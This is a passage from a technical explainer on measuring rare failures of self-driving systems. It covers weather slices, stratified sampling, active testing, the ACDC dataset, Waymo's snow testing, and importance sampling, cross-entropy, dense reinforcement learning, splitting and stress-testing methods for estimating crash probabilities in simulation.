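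Chance can also make a slice look weak. Suppose a detector misses 20% of pedestrians in every kind of rain, and evaluators divide their rain frames into 100 slices of 50 frames each. The worst slice will typically show a miss rate of about 34%. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) reports the same problem in a language model's errors on long documents. Of 34 properties of the questions, 20 were associated with a difference in error rate of at least 10 points. Only one of the 20 passed an ordinary significance test, and none passed after a correction for the number of properties tested. The difference for that one property shrank from 36 points to 5 on a set of questions the researchers had set aside.

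The remedy is to search for slices in one part of the data and measure them in another, but on small datasets this often misses real differences. With 115 to 160 questions in each audit, the procedure of Repantis and colleagues rarely confirmed real differences of 5 to 15 points. Differences had to reach 36 to 47 points before it had an 80% chance of confirming them.

A more basic limit is that Domino can discover only slices present in its dataset, as *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) notes. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about failures with few examples. Their method could not confirm "cars occluded severely by trees" as a weak slice because too few images showed it. These programs are therefore best at finding moderately rare conditions, and they do not replace hazard analysis.

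### How quickly combinations multiply

Conditions also occur together. Suppose the list has ten factors: rain, fog, daylight, road surface, wind, traffic, road type, pedestrians' clothing, obstructed views and dirt on the lens. If each has three levels, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. At 500 frames per combination, the test set would need about 29.5 million labelled frames. HiBug2's output grew similarly, from 183 slices defined by one tag to 713 defined by two and 2,770 defined by three.

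Evaluators can set aside the many combinations that are impossible or have a tiny share. For the rest, software testers often test just enough combinations to cover every pair of levels. Ten factors with three levels each have 405 such pairs, which 15 well-chosen combinations can cover. This is a good way to look for conspicuous failures, such as a detector that finds nobody when fog and darkness coincide. However, it can overlook a failure that needs three conditions at once, and measuring the miss rate for each pair still takes hundreds of frames. Evaluators usually have to choose a few dozen combinations based on their share and expected harm.

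### From a word to a measurement

Everyone who searches for "heavy rain", labels it or calculates its share has to use the same definition. The thresholds below for rain, fog and darkness follow common meteorological or astronomical usage, but the flood threshold is only an example.

| Condition | Measurable definition | Possible records |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | More than 7.6 mm an hour | Rain gauges, weather radar, wiper speed |
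| Fog | Visibility below 1,000 m | Airport sensors, range of the car's lidar |
| Darkness | Sun more than 6° below the horizon | Time and GPS position |
| Flooded road | Water more than 10 cm deep | Road sensors, reports from drivers |

The period of measurement matters as much as the threshold. A ten-minute cloudburst at 30 mm an hour leaves 5 mm in the gauge. If the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly total stays below the 7.6 mm threshold for heavy rain. The gauge may also be several kilometres from the car. Evaluators can better estimate the rain at the camera from radar readings taken every few minutes, or from measurements made by the car itself.

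Testers then search the driving logs for times and places that meet the definition. An image classifier can help, but when the condition is rare, many of the frames it flags can be wrong. Suppose 500 of 100,000 random frames show heavy rain, and the classifier recognises 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 475 frames with heavy rain and 995 without, so only about a third of its hits are correct. People have to check them, as they did when Waymo searched its logs for unusual scenes.

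Checking does not recover the 25 frames that the classifier overlooked. If rain is hard to see in those frames, the test set will contain too large a share of streaked and blurred images, and the measured miss rate will probably be too high. The same can happen when evaluators rank images by how well they match a phrase such as "a street in heavy rain" and label only the best matches. It is safer to find rainy periods in weather records and label a random sample of frames from those periods. Evaluators should not choose frames because the detector failed on them, unless they know each frame's probability of selection and correct for it.

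### Stratified sampling

Suppose the search has produced a large supply of heavy-rain frames. The evaluators randomly draw 5,000 of them and 20,000 ordinary frames, then label them all. This is stratified sampling, which means dividing the cases into groups (strata) and deciding how many to take from each. Weighting the two strata's miss rates, 20% and 2%, by how often each condition occurs gives the same overall rate as before, 2.09%.

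In heavy rain, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 5,000), or 0.57 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points for the 500 rainy frames in a random sample of 100,000. The 95% interval now runs from 18.9% to 21.1%, which is narrow enough to distinguish 20% from 18%. For ordinary frames, the standard error is 0.099 points. Because the strata are independent samples, their errors combine as

standard error = √((0.005 × 0.57)² + (0.995 × 0.099)²) ≈ 0.099 percentage points.

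Nearly all of the uncertainty in the overall rate comes from the ordinary frames, which make up 99.5% of driving. More rain frames would barely reduce it. In fact, a random sample of the same total size would measure the overall rate slightly better:

| Sample | Heavy-rain frames | Standard error in heavy rain | Standard error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 100,000 frames | 500 | 1.8 points | 0.045 points |
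| Random, 25,000 frames | 125 | 3.6 points | 0.090 points |
| Stratified, 25,000 frames | 5,000 | 0.57 points | 0.099 points |
| Best 25,000 for the overall rate | 354 | 2.1 points | 0.089 points |

The last row follows the standard rule of sampling each stratum in proportion to its share times the standard deviation of a single case, √(p(1 − p)). By that rule, only 1.4% of the frames should show heavy rain. If a miss in heavy rain does ten times the harm of an ordinary miss, and the evaluators want to estimate expected harm, the figure rises to 12.6%, or about 3,100 frames. Taking 5,000 makes sense only if they want to know the miss rate in heavy rain for its own sake.

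The estimate also depends on heavy rain's share. If the true share is 0.6% instead of 0.5%, the overall rate is 2.11%, a change well within the sampling error.

Only labelled frames count towards the 25,000. A fleet driving at random would have to record about a million frames to get 5,000 with heavy rain. It already records those frames in ordinary service, and the search avoids having to label the other 995,000.

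### Active testing

Stratified sampling gives every frame in a stratum the same chance of being selected. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name that gives each unlabelled case its own probability of selection. The evaluators start with a pool of cases and can afford to label only some of them. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the tested model's loss on each case. The evaluators pick the next case at random, with probability proportional to its predicted loss, and label it. They can then retrain the surrogate with the new label and pick again.

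On its own, this procedure would make the tested model look worse than it is, because it favours hard cases. The weights correct for that. With a pool of N cases and M labels, the estimate is the average of each labelled case's loss times its weight, where the case in position m has the weight

v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

and q is the probability with which the method picked that case at that step. If every remaining case is equally likely, q equals 1 / (N − m + 1) and each weight is 1, which gives the ordinary average. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, a first case that was five times as likely as average to be picked has a weight of 0.28. One that was half as likely has a weight of 1.9.

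The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, provided that every case has some chance of selection. But a poor surrogate makes the estimate erratic. If the surrogate gives a frame only a twentieth of the average selection probability and the detector missed a pedestrian in it, that single miss has a weight of 18. For this reason, Kossen and colleagues advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate unless computing power is very short. The surrogate's predictions would always match the tested model's, so they couldn't reveal errors the model makes with confidence. The researchers found that an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models, was a robust choice.

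Active testing can only choose from cases already in the pool. If a pool of 10,000 random frames contains 50 with heavy rain, the method can at most choose those 50 more often. It also usually estimates the average loss over the whole pool, to which heavy rain contributes little. Evaluators who want the miss rate in heavy rain should first collect a large pool of heavy-rain frames and then use active testing within it.

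### ACDC, a dataset of bad weather

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected real images for semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or person. They had looked through the 10,000 images with pixel labels in the BDD100K driving dataset and found only 1,346 taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, of which 23 showed fog. Their dataset, *ACDC*, has 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 taken at night.

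The researchers recorded several days of video in Switzerland, mostly in cities. Each recording has only one of the four conditions, so the foggy ones were made by day without rain or snow. They kept the parts in which the condition was intense and selected varied, complicated scenes by hand. Any two images from one recording are at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. The researchers also drove each route again by day in clear weather, and an algorithm used the GPS tracks to match every image with a clear view of the same place. They divided the training, validation and test images by location so that the same place would not appear in more than one set. They keep the labels for the 2,000 test images private.

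Bad visibility makes images hard to label correctly, so annotators worked in two stages. They first labelled the pixels they could identify beyond doubt from the image alone. They then used the matched clear view and the surrounding video to fill in or correct what they could. For example, a patch of white might turn out to be road. They marked pixels whose label changed between the two stages as "invalid", meaning that the image alone doesn't show clearly what they are. These pixels still count in the standard score. Without the second stage, the murkiest regions would have had no labels, and a model's errors there would have gone unnoticed. Labelling took 3.3 hours per image on average. At that speed, labelling one image for each of the 59,049 combinations would take about 195,000 hours.

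The matched views, taken when the car returns in clear weather, show the same roads and buildings but not the same pedestrians. Annotators had to rely on the video to label pedestrians.

Segmentation is scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). To calculate it, researchers divide the number of pixels that both the model and the annotators assigned to a class by the number that either assigned to it, then average the results over all classes. In 2021, five models trained only on Cityscapes, a dataset of clear daytime streets, scored between 33% and 44% on ACDC. HRNet, then a leading model, scored 35.3%. When the researchers trained it on ACDC instead, it scored 75.0%. An HRNet trained and tested on Cityscapes scored 80.4%.

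Most of the original gap therefore came from the training data. RefineNet, an older model, beat HRNet by 8 points when both were trained only on clear weather, but lost by 10 when both were trained on ACDC. A developer who used the first comparison to choose a model for a car would have picked the worse one if the training data included bad weather.

Scores without ACDC labels have risen a great deal since 2021, when the best of eight methods that learned from labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images reached 45.7%. In this setting, *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports 72.9% on the test set and *Ultra* (2026) reports 73.0%, both with stronger underlying models. Each claims the best result, but HyperAI's *Domain Adaptation On Cityscapes To Acdc*, a leaderboard that gathers results from papers, lists the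 methods SoRA at 78.8% and Rein at 77.6%. Training only on clear weather still handicaps small models, several of which scored between 46% and 50% on the validation images in *Semantic Prism* (2026).

Night remains the hardest condition. HRNet scored 65.3% at night and 77.7% in rain. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), a much larger model trained on all the conditions scored above 80% on the validation images for fog, rain and snow, but 62.1% at night. In *LiDSeg* (2026), a smaller model trained with ACDC labels matched HRNet's old score with 75.07%, and it also did worst at night.

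These figures don't measure how often models fail on Swiss roads, because the researchers chose intense weather and complicated scenes, and the four conditions have equal numbers of images whatever their shares of actual driving. Weighting the four scores by those shares wouldn't fix this, because mIoU is not a simple average over images. For example, RefineNet's four scores average 64.0%, but its score on all the images together is 65.3%. To get an mIoU for a particular city, evaluators have to weight the pixel counts before dividing them.

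In a second task in ACDC, models also had to give a confidence for each pixel and gained credit for low confidence in invalid regions. Most of the models did worse with their own confidence scores than with the same confidence for every pixel. Active testing might therefore direct annotators to the wrong frames if its surrogate relied on such scores.

### Waymo's winter testing

Companies that operate cars can collect examples of different weather on a larger scale. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares for snow. Waymo divides winter roads into types, including icy streets, slush, tyre tracks through light snow, and well-ploughed roads. It sends cars to snowy places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and says they have driven tens of thousands of miles in diverse snowy conditions. Each car also gathers weather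 data as it drives, which should make it easier to match the logs with the conditions.

Waymo tests extreme situations, such as losing grip on ice, on closed courses. It simulates events too rare to wait for, such as the early 2025 snowfall in New Orleans, which it calls a once-in-100-year event. Hunt (2026), a reporter for PhillyVoice, described the following winter's tests in six places. In Philadelphia, the cars had driven themselves since December with a person at the wheel, but the company's footage from the city showed a freshly ploughed road. Waymo was also studying how each city clears its roads, since a condition such as "six hours after heavy snow" means something different in each.

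Waymo's account describes a method but gives no failure rates. Tens of thousands of miles contain enough frames to measure how often a detector misses a pedestrian, but they are weak evidence about crashes. If the cars had driven 50,000 miles in snow without crashing, the 3/n rule would only show, with 95% confidence, that they crash less than once in about 17,000 miles of snow.

### What goes wrong with real examples

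The 5,000 heavy-rain frames in the stratified sample are less informative than they look if they come from a few storms, because frames from one storm resemble each other. Suppose each of 50 storms supplied 100 frames. If k is the number of frames per storm and ρ the correlation between two frames from the same storm, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

If the correlation is a modest 0.1, the factor is 3.3 and the standard error in heavy rain rises from 0.57 points to 1.9, which is no better than 500 independent frames would give. If the evaluators take only 10 frames from each of 500 storms, the standard error is 0.78 points for the same labelling cost. Leaving 20 seconds between images, as ACDC does, removes near-duplicates, but two images from one storm still have much in common.

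The recorded storms may also be unrepresentative. A fleet that operates in three cities records rain only in those cities and at the hours when its cars are busy. If most of the heavy rain it recorded fell on winter evenings, the miss rate in rain includes the effect of darkness, and more frames from the same evenings won't separate the two. The equipment can differ between conditions too. For ACDC, the camera was outside the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so comparing rain with clear weather also compares two camera positions.

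Rain obscures pedestrians from annotators as well as from the detector, so labeling errors tend to hide the detector's errors. Suppose the detector misses 200 of 1,000 pedestrians in heavy rain, and the annotators overlook 50, including 40 of those 200. The measured miss rate is then 160 out of 950, or 16.8%, instead of 20%. The other 10 pedestrians the annotators overlooked count as false alarms, because the detector found them. A larger sample does not reduce this bias. Evaluators can reduce it by showing annotators the video and the lidar data. They can estimate it by having several people label the same frames independently, although all of them may overlook the same pedestrian.

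Driving data often contains no examples of the worst weather, because nobody drove in it. Waymo says it sets guidelines for when its cars will operate in local conditions, and human drivers also stay home in the heaviest storms. If a company reliably stops its service before a storm, the storm is not part of the base distribution and evaluators don't need a miss rate for it. But a cloudburst can start while a car is carrying a passenger, and a road that was dry an hour earlier can flood. If evaluators measured the miss rate in rainfall up to 30 mm an hour and extended the curve to 80, they would be guessing, because at some point water may cover the lens completely and the miss rate may jump. To measure the miss rate in rain that heavy, they have to create the storm on a test track or in a simulator.

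## Estimating the probability of rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, evaluators can create a cloudburst whenever they need one and send a car into it thousands of times without endangering anyone. They can also test the whole car instead of its pedestrian detector alone. A missed pedestrian may do no harm if the detector finds them a moment later, so the evaluators let each simulated drive, or run, continue until it is clear whether the car hits anything. They then estimate how often the car would hit something under the base distribution.

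### Defining a failure

Evaluators first choose a safety measure, a number that they can compute for every run and that is lower for more dangerous runs. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, use the time to collision, which is roughly how many seconds would pass before the car hit another vehicle if both kept their current course and speed. The lowest value during a run is the run's score. The failure probability is then

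p = probability that the score is at or below a chosen threshold,

where everything that varies between runs, such as the vehicles' starting positions and the other drivers' behaviour, follows the base distribution. A higher threshold also counts near misses as failures.

Evaluators can estimate the probability of a collision in heavy rain by simulating heavy rain in every run, then weight that estimate by how often heavy rain occurs. This avoids the extra runs needed to encounter heavy rain by chance, but collisions can still be rare in the rainy runs.

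### The cost of plain random simulation

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo simulation, is to draw n runs at random from the base distribution and count the failures. The standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), as for any rate. For a rare event the useful quantity is the relative error ε, which is the standard error divided by p. When p is small, ε is close to √(1 / (n × p)), so the number of runs needed is

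n ≈ 1 / (p × ε²).

If the probability of failure, p, is 0.00001 and the evaluators want a relative error of 10%, they need 10 million runs, which will contain about 100 failures. A 10% error requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. For a 95% confidence interval that extends 10% to either side, they need 38 million runs.

A very simple simulator can run enough simulations to collect many rare failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) ran about 800 million simulations of a road junction over three weeks and collected between 1,017 and 1,892 failures in each of four scenarios. Realistic simulators are far slower. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) needed 26 hours for 2,000 runs of a commercial truck's driving software. At that speed, 10 million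 runs would take about 15 years.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing them from a proposal distribution in which failures are more common. Evaluators correct for the change with importance weights, as they did for the rain frames. Let b(x) be the probability of run x under the base distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution. Let I(x) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then, summing over all possible runs,

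p = Σ I(x) × b(x) = Σ I(x) × (b(x) / q(x)) × q(x).

The last expression is the average of I(x) × b(x) / q(x) over runs drawn from the proposal. To estimate p, evaluators therefore add up the weights b(x) / q(x) of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs. The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every run that could fail.

For example, suppose another car cuts in closely in one run out of 1,000, and 1% of these cut-ins end in a collision. If nothing else causes collisions, p is 0.00001. The evaluators choose a proposal in which half the runs have a close cut-in, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. In 10,000 runs they expect 5,000 close cut-ins and 50 collisions, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001. The relative error is 14%, and plain simulation would need 5 million runs to achieve the same error.

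The ideal proposal would contain only runs that fail, in proportion to their base probabilities:

q*(x) = I(x) × b(x) / p.

Every run would then fail and have weight p, so a single run would give the exact failure probability, as Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. But evaluators could construct this proposal only if they already knew p and which runs fail, in which case they wouldn't need the test.

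The ideal is still a useful target. A good proposal must both produce many failures and keep their relative frequencies, so that the weights stay similar. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn that a badly chosen proposal can make the weights so uneven that the estimate is worse than one from plain simulation.

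### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method approaches the ideal proposal in rounds. The evaluators choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, then repeat these steps:

1. Draw runs from the current proposal, which in the first round is the base distribution.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous runs pass, for example the worst 10%. If it would be stricter than the real threshold, use the real one.
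3. Give each run that passes the threshold its importance weight.
4. Choose new parameters so that the proposal fits these weighted runs as closely as possible.

Once the real threshold has been reached, they draw fresh runs from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

Consider a case in which only the speed of a car cutting in varies. It follows a bell curve, and the tested car collides if the speed is more than 4 standard deviations above average, which happens 32 times in a million. If the evaluators adjust only the centre of the curve, step 4 moves it to the weighted average speed of the dangerous runs. With enough runs in each round, the proposal changes like this:

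| Round | Centre of the proposal | Threshold | Runs that end in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.003% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 3.04 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 25% |
| Final runs | 4.23 | 4 | 59% |

A thousand runs from the final proposal give a relative error of about 7%, which plain simulation would need 7 million runs to match. In general, "as closely as possible" in step 4 means with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The weights in step 3 make the proposal approach the distribution of dangerous runs in real traffic, rather than the dangerous runs that the previous proposal made more likely.

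### A test on a simulated highway

O'Kelly and colleagues applied this method to a much harder problem. They simulated six vehicles on about 2 km of the I-80 highway in California. One was the car under test, and the others imitated human drivers. The researchers trained neural networks to drive these other vehicles, using videos of real traffic, until a second network could hardly distinguish the simulated driving from the recorded driving. They trained several of these driving networks and used the differences between them to define a range of driving styles.

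Each run drew the vehicles' positions, angles and starting speeds, and 404 numbers that determined the driving style. With around 500 quantities to adjust, weights can easily become erratic, so the researchers let the proposal shift each driving-style number only slightly, which also kept the drivers plausible. Under the learned proposal, other vehicles boxed in the tested car, and those behind it were 20% faster.

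For a car that steered mainly by lidar, the estimated failures per million runs, with standard errors, were these:

| Time-to-collision threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Weighted, 100,000 runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14.1 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 100 ± 31.6 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

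At the rarest threshold, only two of the 100,000 plain runs failed. The weighted estimate has a smaller standard error, and plain simulation would have needed about two and a half times as many runs to match it. At 0.20 seconds, where failures are a hundred times as common, weighting did not improve the estimate.

The 100,000 weighted runs also exclude the 500,000 runs used to learn the proposal, in 100 rounds of 5,000. If the researchers had used all 600,000 runs for plain simulation, the standard error at the rarest threshold would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the weighted estimate. The method did better with a second car, which steered by camera images and took 15 times as long to simulate. For that car, the researchers used only 20,000 runs for learning and 50,000 for measurement. At its rarest threshold, the weighted estimate was 59 ± 18 per million, compared with 113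 ± 46 from 50,000 plain runs.

The weighted estimates for the second car were below the plain ones at all four thresholds, once by 2.5 standard errors. The lidar car's estimate at 0.19 seconds was also 2.5 standard errors below the estimate from 1.3 million plain runs. The thresholds overlap and these differences could be chance, but a proposal that rarely produces some kinds of failure would also typically give low estimates.

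Later methods mostly improve the proposal. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) uses the slope of the safety measure to move runs towards failure. Sarkar and Czarnecki search over eight categories of driving behaviour, such as cutting in fast and close, and report a 33% speed-up over the cross-entropy method. Engineers can also see from their proposal which behaviour leads to collisions. *Flow to Rare Events* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses normalizing flows, networks that can generate complicated scenarios and compute their exact probabilities, which are needed to calculate importance weights. The method needed 86.1% fewer tests than plain simulation to estimate a collision rate for a car following another. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and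 Kochenderfer, 2024) lets the proposal depend on the simulation's current state, and its estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods on four systems.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The largest reported reduction in simulated testing comes from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). In its simulations, the vehicles around the one being tested choose a manoeuvre every tenth of a second, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all these choices. If a proposal changed the probabilities by 5% at each of 200 steps, the weight of a single run could reach 1.05^200, or about 17,000. Feng and colleagues avoid this by changing the probabilities only at selected moments, when a neural network sets the probability that a selected vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre. Traffic stays natural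 at all other steps, so they have a weight of 1 and don't affect the product.

They trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Very few steps in ordinary traffic are dangerous, so most of the training data contained no useful information. The researchers removed the harmless steps and joined the rest together, which is why they call the method "dense". In a preliminary experiment, where the aim was only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. When they left those steps in, the network learned nothing. For the main task, they based the reward on the variance of the estimate, so the network learned to make the estimate precise and not just to cause as many crashes as possible.

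In natural traffic on 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about 0.16 times per million runs. The target was a 90% confidence interval extending 30% to either side of the estimate, which takes about 30 crashes and therefore 190 million runs in natural traffic. The trained environment reached that precision in 91,000 runs on average, about 2,100 times fewer. These counts don't include the training. The reduction was about 940-fold for trips of 25 km and about 2,400-fold at a simulated German roundabout.

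Feng and colleagues checked the weighted estimates against 234 million plain runs. The overall crash rate and the rates for different types and severities of crash agreed within the precision of the test. This agreement is much stronger evidence than a small standard error, because the plain runs don't depend on the proposal distribution.

They then tested a real car on two tracks, adding simulated traffic to its sensor data. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on a highway track and 117 on an urban one, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic. No one could run millions of tests on a track, so these reductions of more than 100,000-fold don't have the same independent check.

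### Splitting and subset simulation

Splitting, which needs no proposal distribution, divides the path to failure into stages and estimates the probability of passing from each stage to the next. For instance, if one run in ten comes within 3 seconds of a collision, one in ten of those comes within 2 seconds, and so on through five stages, the failure probability is 0.1^5 = 0.00001.

The evaluators start with, say, 1,000 runs and keep the 100 that come closest to a collision. They copy each of these up to the moment it first crossed the threshold, then simulate the remainder of each copy with new random events, until they have 1,000 runs that have all passed the first stage. They repeat this for each later stage. If the stages were independent, about 5,000 full or partial runs would give a relative error of 21%, while plain simulation would need 2.2 million runs to match it. The real error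 is larger because copied runs share their beginnings.

*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) tested adaptive splitting on a car changing lanes around an obstacle. The only random element was the error of the car's lidar detector, which was modelled from 65,500 real observations. The test started with 250 runs and discarded the 25 safest at each stage. Splitting estimated the probabilities of breaking three traffic rules as 0.0088, 0.0015 and 0.0047, compared with 0.0091, 0.0020 and 0.0036 from 100,000 plain simulation runs. For a fourth rule, splitting gave 0.00035 and plain simulation gave 0.000048, but the plain simulation estimate is based on only about five violations.

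These averages look good, but the five repetitions behind them varied widely. For the second rule, the spread was 0.0021, larger than the probability itself. If each stage keeps 90% of the runs, reaching a probability of 0.002 takes about 59 stages, which adds about 1,500 partial runs to the first 250. The same total number of plain runs would have had a standard error of about 0.0011. Splitting is more useful when failures are much rarer than 0.002.

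Subset simulation uses the same product of probabilities, but evaluators create new runs by making small random changes to an earlier run's inputs, such as the starting speeds, rather than by restarting it partway through. They keep the changed version if it is still dangerous enough. Engineers consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods for automated driving, said they already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply to scenarios with many variables.

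### Finding the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way a system can fail. A reinforcement learning program adds disturbances to the simulation, such as errors in the measured position of another vehicle. It receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances and a large penalty if the run ends without a collision. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions by using errors that are as probable as possible.

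Warner and colleagues ran this search on the truck software in a scenario where a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck. None of the 2,000 plain runs ended in a collision. After training, adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on random sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to a collision, and retrains on those. It caused collisions in only 3.1% of its runs, but they were more varied and required errors that were much more probable. Four of these nine collisions were unavoidable by the time the truck would have had to brake, and the other five resulted from mistakes by the planning software.

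The 94.6% figure measures how effective the search is, not how often the truck would crash. The plain runs are better evidence of the crash rate. None of the 2,000 failed, so by the 3/n rule the collision probability in this scenario is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, assuming that the position errors are realistic. The true probability could be anywhere below that bound, such as 0.1% or one in a billion.

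A failure found by searching can't be included in the weighted sum until someone estimates its probability, though engineers who only want to fix the fault may not need that estimate. The probability of the most likely failure can also be far below the total, because there may be many others. If the most likely failure has a probability of one in a million and 100 others each have half that, the total is 51 in a million.

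### How an estimate can miss most failures

A proposal can produce thousands of failures and still give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a car's only failures are sideswiping another vehicle, with probability 0.00001, and rear-ending one, with probability 0.00009, so the true failure probability is 0.0001. The cross-entropy method happens to find the sideswipes early and learns a proposal in which half the runs end in a sideswipe but only one in a million ends in a rear-end collision.

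In 10,000 runs, the evaluators see about 5,000 sideswipes, each with a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002. There is a 99% chance that they see no rear-end collisions, in which case their estimate is 5,000 × 0.00002 / 10,000 = 0.00001, a tenth of the true probability. The calculated standard error is only 1% of the estimate, because every failure they observed has the same weight.

In the remaining 1% of tests, a rear-end collision occurs. Its weight is 0.00009 / 0.000001 = 90, which raises the estimate to about 0.009, or 90 times the truth. The method is unbiased because the average over all possible tests is correct, but almost any single test gives a figure that is far too low. To reach a true relative error of 10%, the evaluators would need 81 million runs with this proposal, compared with one million runs of plain simulation.

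Something similar happened when Innes and Ramamoorthy tried the cross-entropy method. For a rule against unnecessary braking, 100,000 plain runs gave a violation probability of 0.002, while the cross-entropy method gave 7.6 × 10^−22. For another rule, violations became more frequent from round to round while the estimate of their probability fell. This suggests that the method had learned to produce a few very improbable violations and was missing the common ones. It had only 250 runs per round, compared with 5,000 in the main highway test, so more runs might have prevented the largest errors.

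Feng and colleagues also had this problem in one variant of their training, in which the network learned only from runs it generated with its own current proposal. The tested car crashed more and more often, but the weighted crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training runs with a fixed, more general proposal.

### Guarding against missed failures

The simplest check is to also make some plain runs. In the example, 100,000 plain runs would contain about 10 failures, but the estimate predicts one. This check works as long as failures are common enough to appear in a practical number of plain runs.

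Evaluators can also limit the damage from a bad proposal by mixing the base distribution into it. If a tenth of all runs come from the base distribution, no run can have a weight above 10, and the number of runs needed for a 10% error falls from 81 million to about 8 million. That is still eight times as many as plain simulation needs.

Evaluators can also calculate a confidence limit from the largest weight that any run could have, instead of the weights that occurred. They can work out this maximum from the two distributions without knowing which runs fail. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops guarantees of this general type, which hold for a finite number of runs. In the example, if the maximum is 90, a standard formula called Hoeffding's inequality allows the true probability to exceed the estimate by up to 1.1. No probability can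 exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out, but it does show that the estimate, however precise it looks, doesn't prove that the failure probability is low.

Arief and colleagues aim for an upper bound on the failure probability that stays valid even if the search has missed some failures. Their method relies on a geometric condition: if a run fails, any run at least as extreme in every respect must fail too. So if the car survives a cut-in at a certain speed and distance, it will also survive any cut-in that is both slower and farther away. The method treats a run as safe only if the car survived a tested run at least as extreme in every respect, and counts all other runs as potential failures. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of that larger set. In the example, the untested rear-end collisions would count as failures, so the bound would be too high instead of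 too low. The bound gets closer to the true probability with more runs and a neural network that describes the boundary well.

Real driving may not meet the condition. A car might brake at once for a vehicle that cuts in very closely but react too late to one slightly farther ahead. The evaluators would then wrongly treat some dangerous runs as safe, and the bound would no longer be guaranteed.

When a system has very few variables, evaluators can search the whole input space. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate model, as active testing does, to choose the next runs. For systems with two variables, it evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points covering the whole space. With ten variables, a grid that fine would have about 10^27 points.

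### The assumed base distribution

All these methods estimate the failure probability under the base distribution written into the simulator. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this probability is meaningful only to the extent that the distribution can be estimated. They trained their simulated drivers on recordings of people driving among other human drivers, which don't show how people behave around an automated car.

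Small errors in a simulator's probabilities can compound. If a collision requires another driver to make 20 aggressive choices in a row, and the simulator understates the probability of each by 10%, it understates the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of about eight. Evaluators can test how much such assumptions matter by reweighting the same runs, for instance as if tailgating were twice as common, but this works only for behaviour that occurs in the simulator.

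Evaluators can use crash statistics to correct the assumed frequencies. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) notes that simulated traffic can reproduce ordinary driving well and still have the wrong crash rate, because recorded driving contains so few crashes. Its method adjusts how often simulated drivers make each kind of error until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. Suppose that, in a given number of simulated miles, distraction causes 4 rear-end collisions and 1 sideswipe, while misjudged gaps cause 2 rear-end collisions and 3 sideswipes. If the real figures are 8 rear-end collisions and 7 sideswipes, the evaluators should keep the frequency of distraction the same and double the frequency of misjudged gaps. This assumes that twice as many errors cause twice as many crashes, which the paper calls a simplifying but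 necessary assumption.

Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the shape of the road and left weather for later work. To estimate a collision rate in heavy rain, evaluators would also need to know how people drive in it and how far cars skid, and they would need simulated sensor data that resembles real data.

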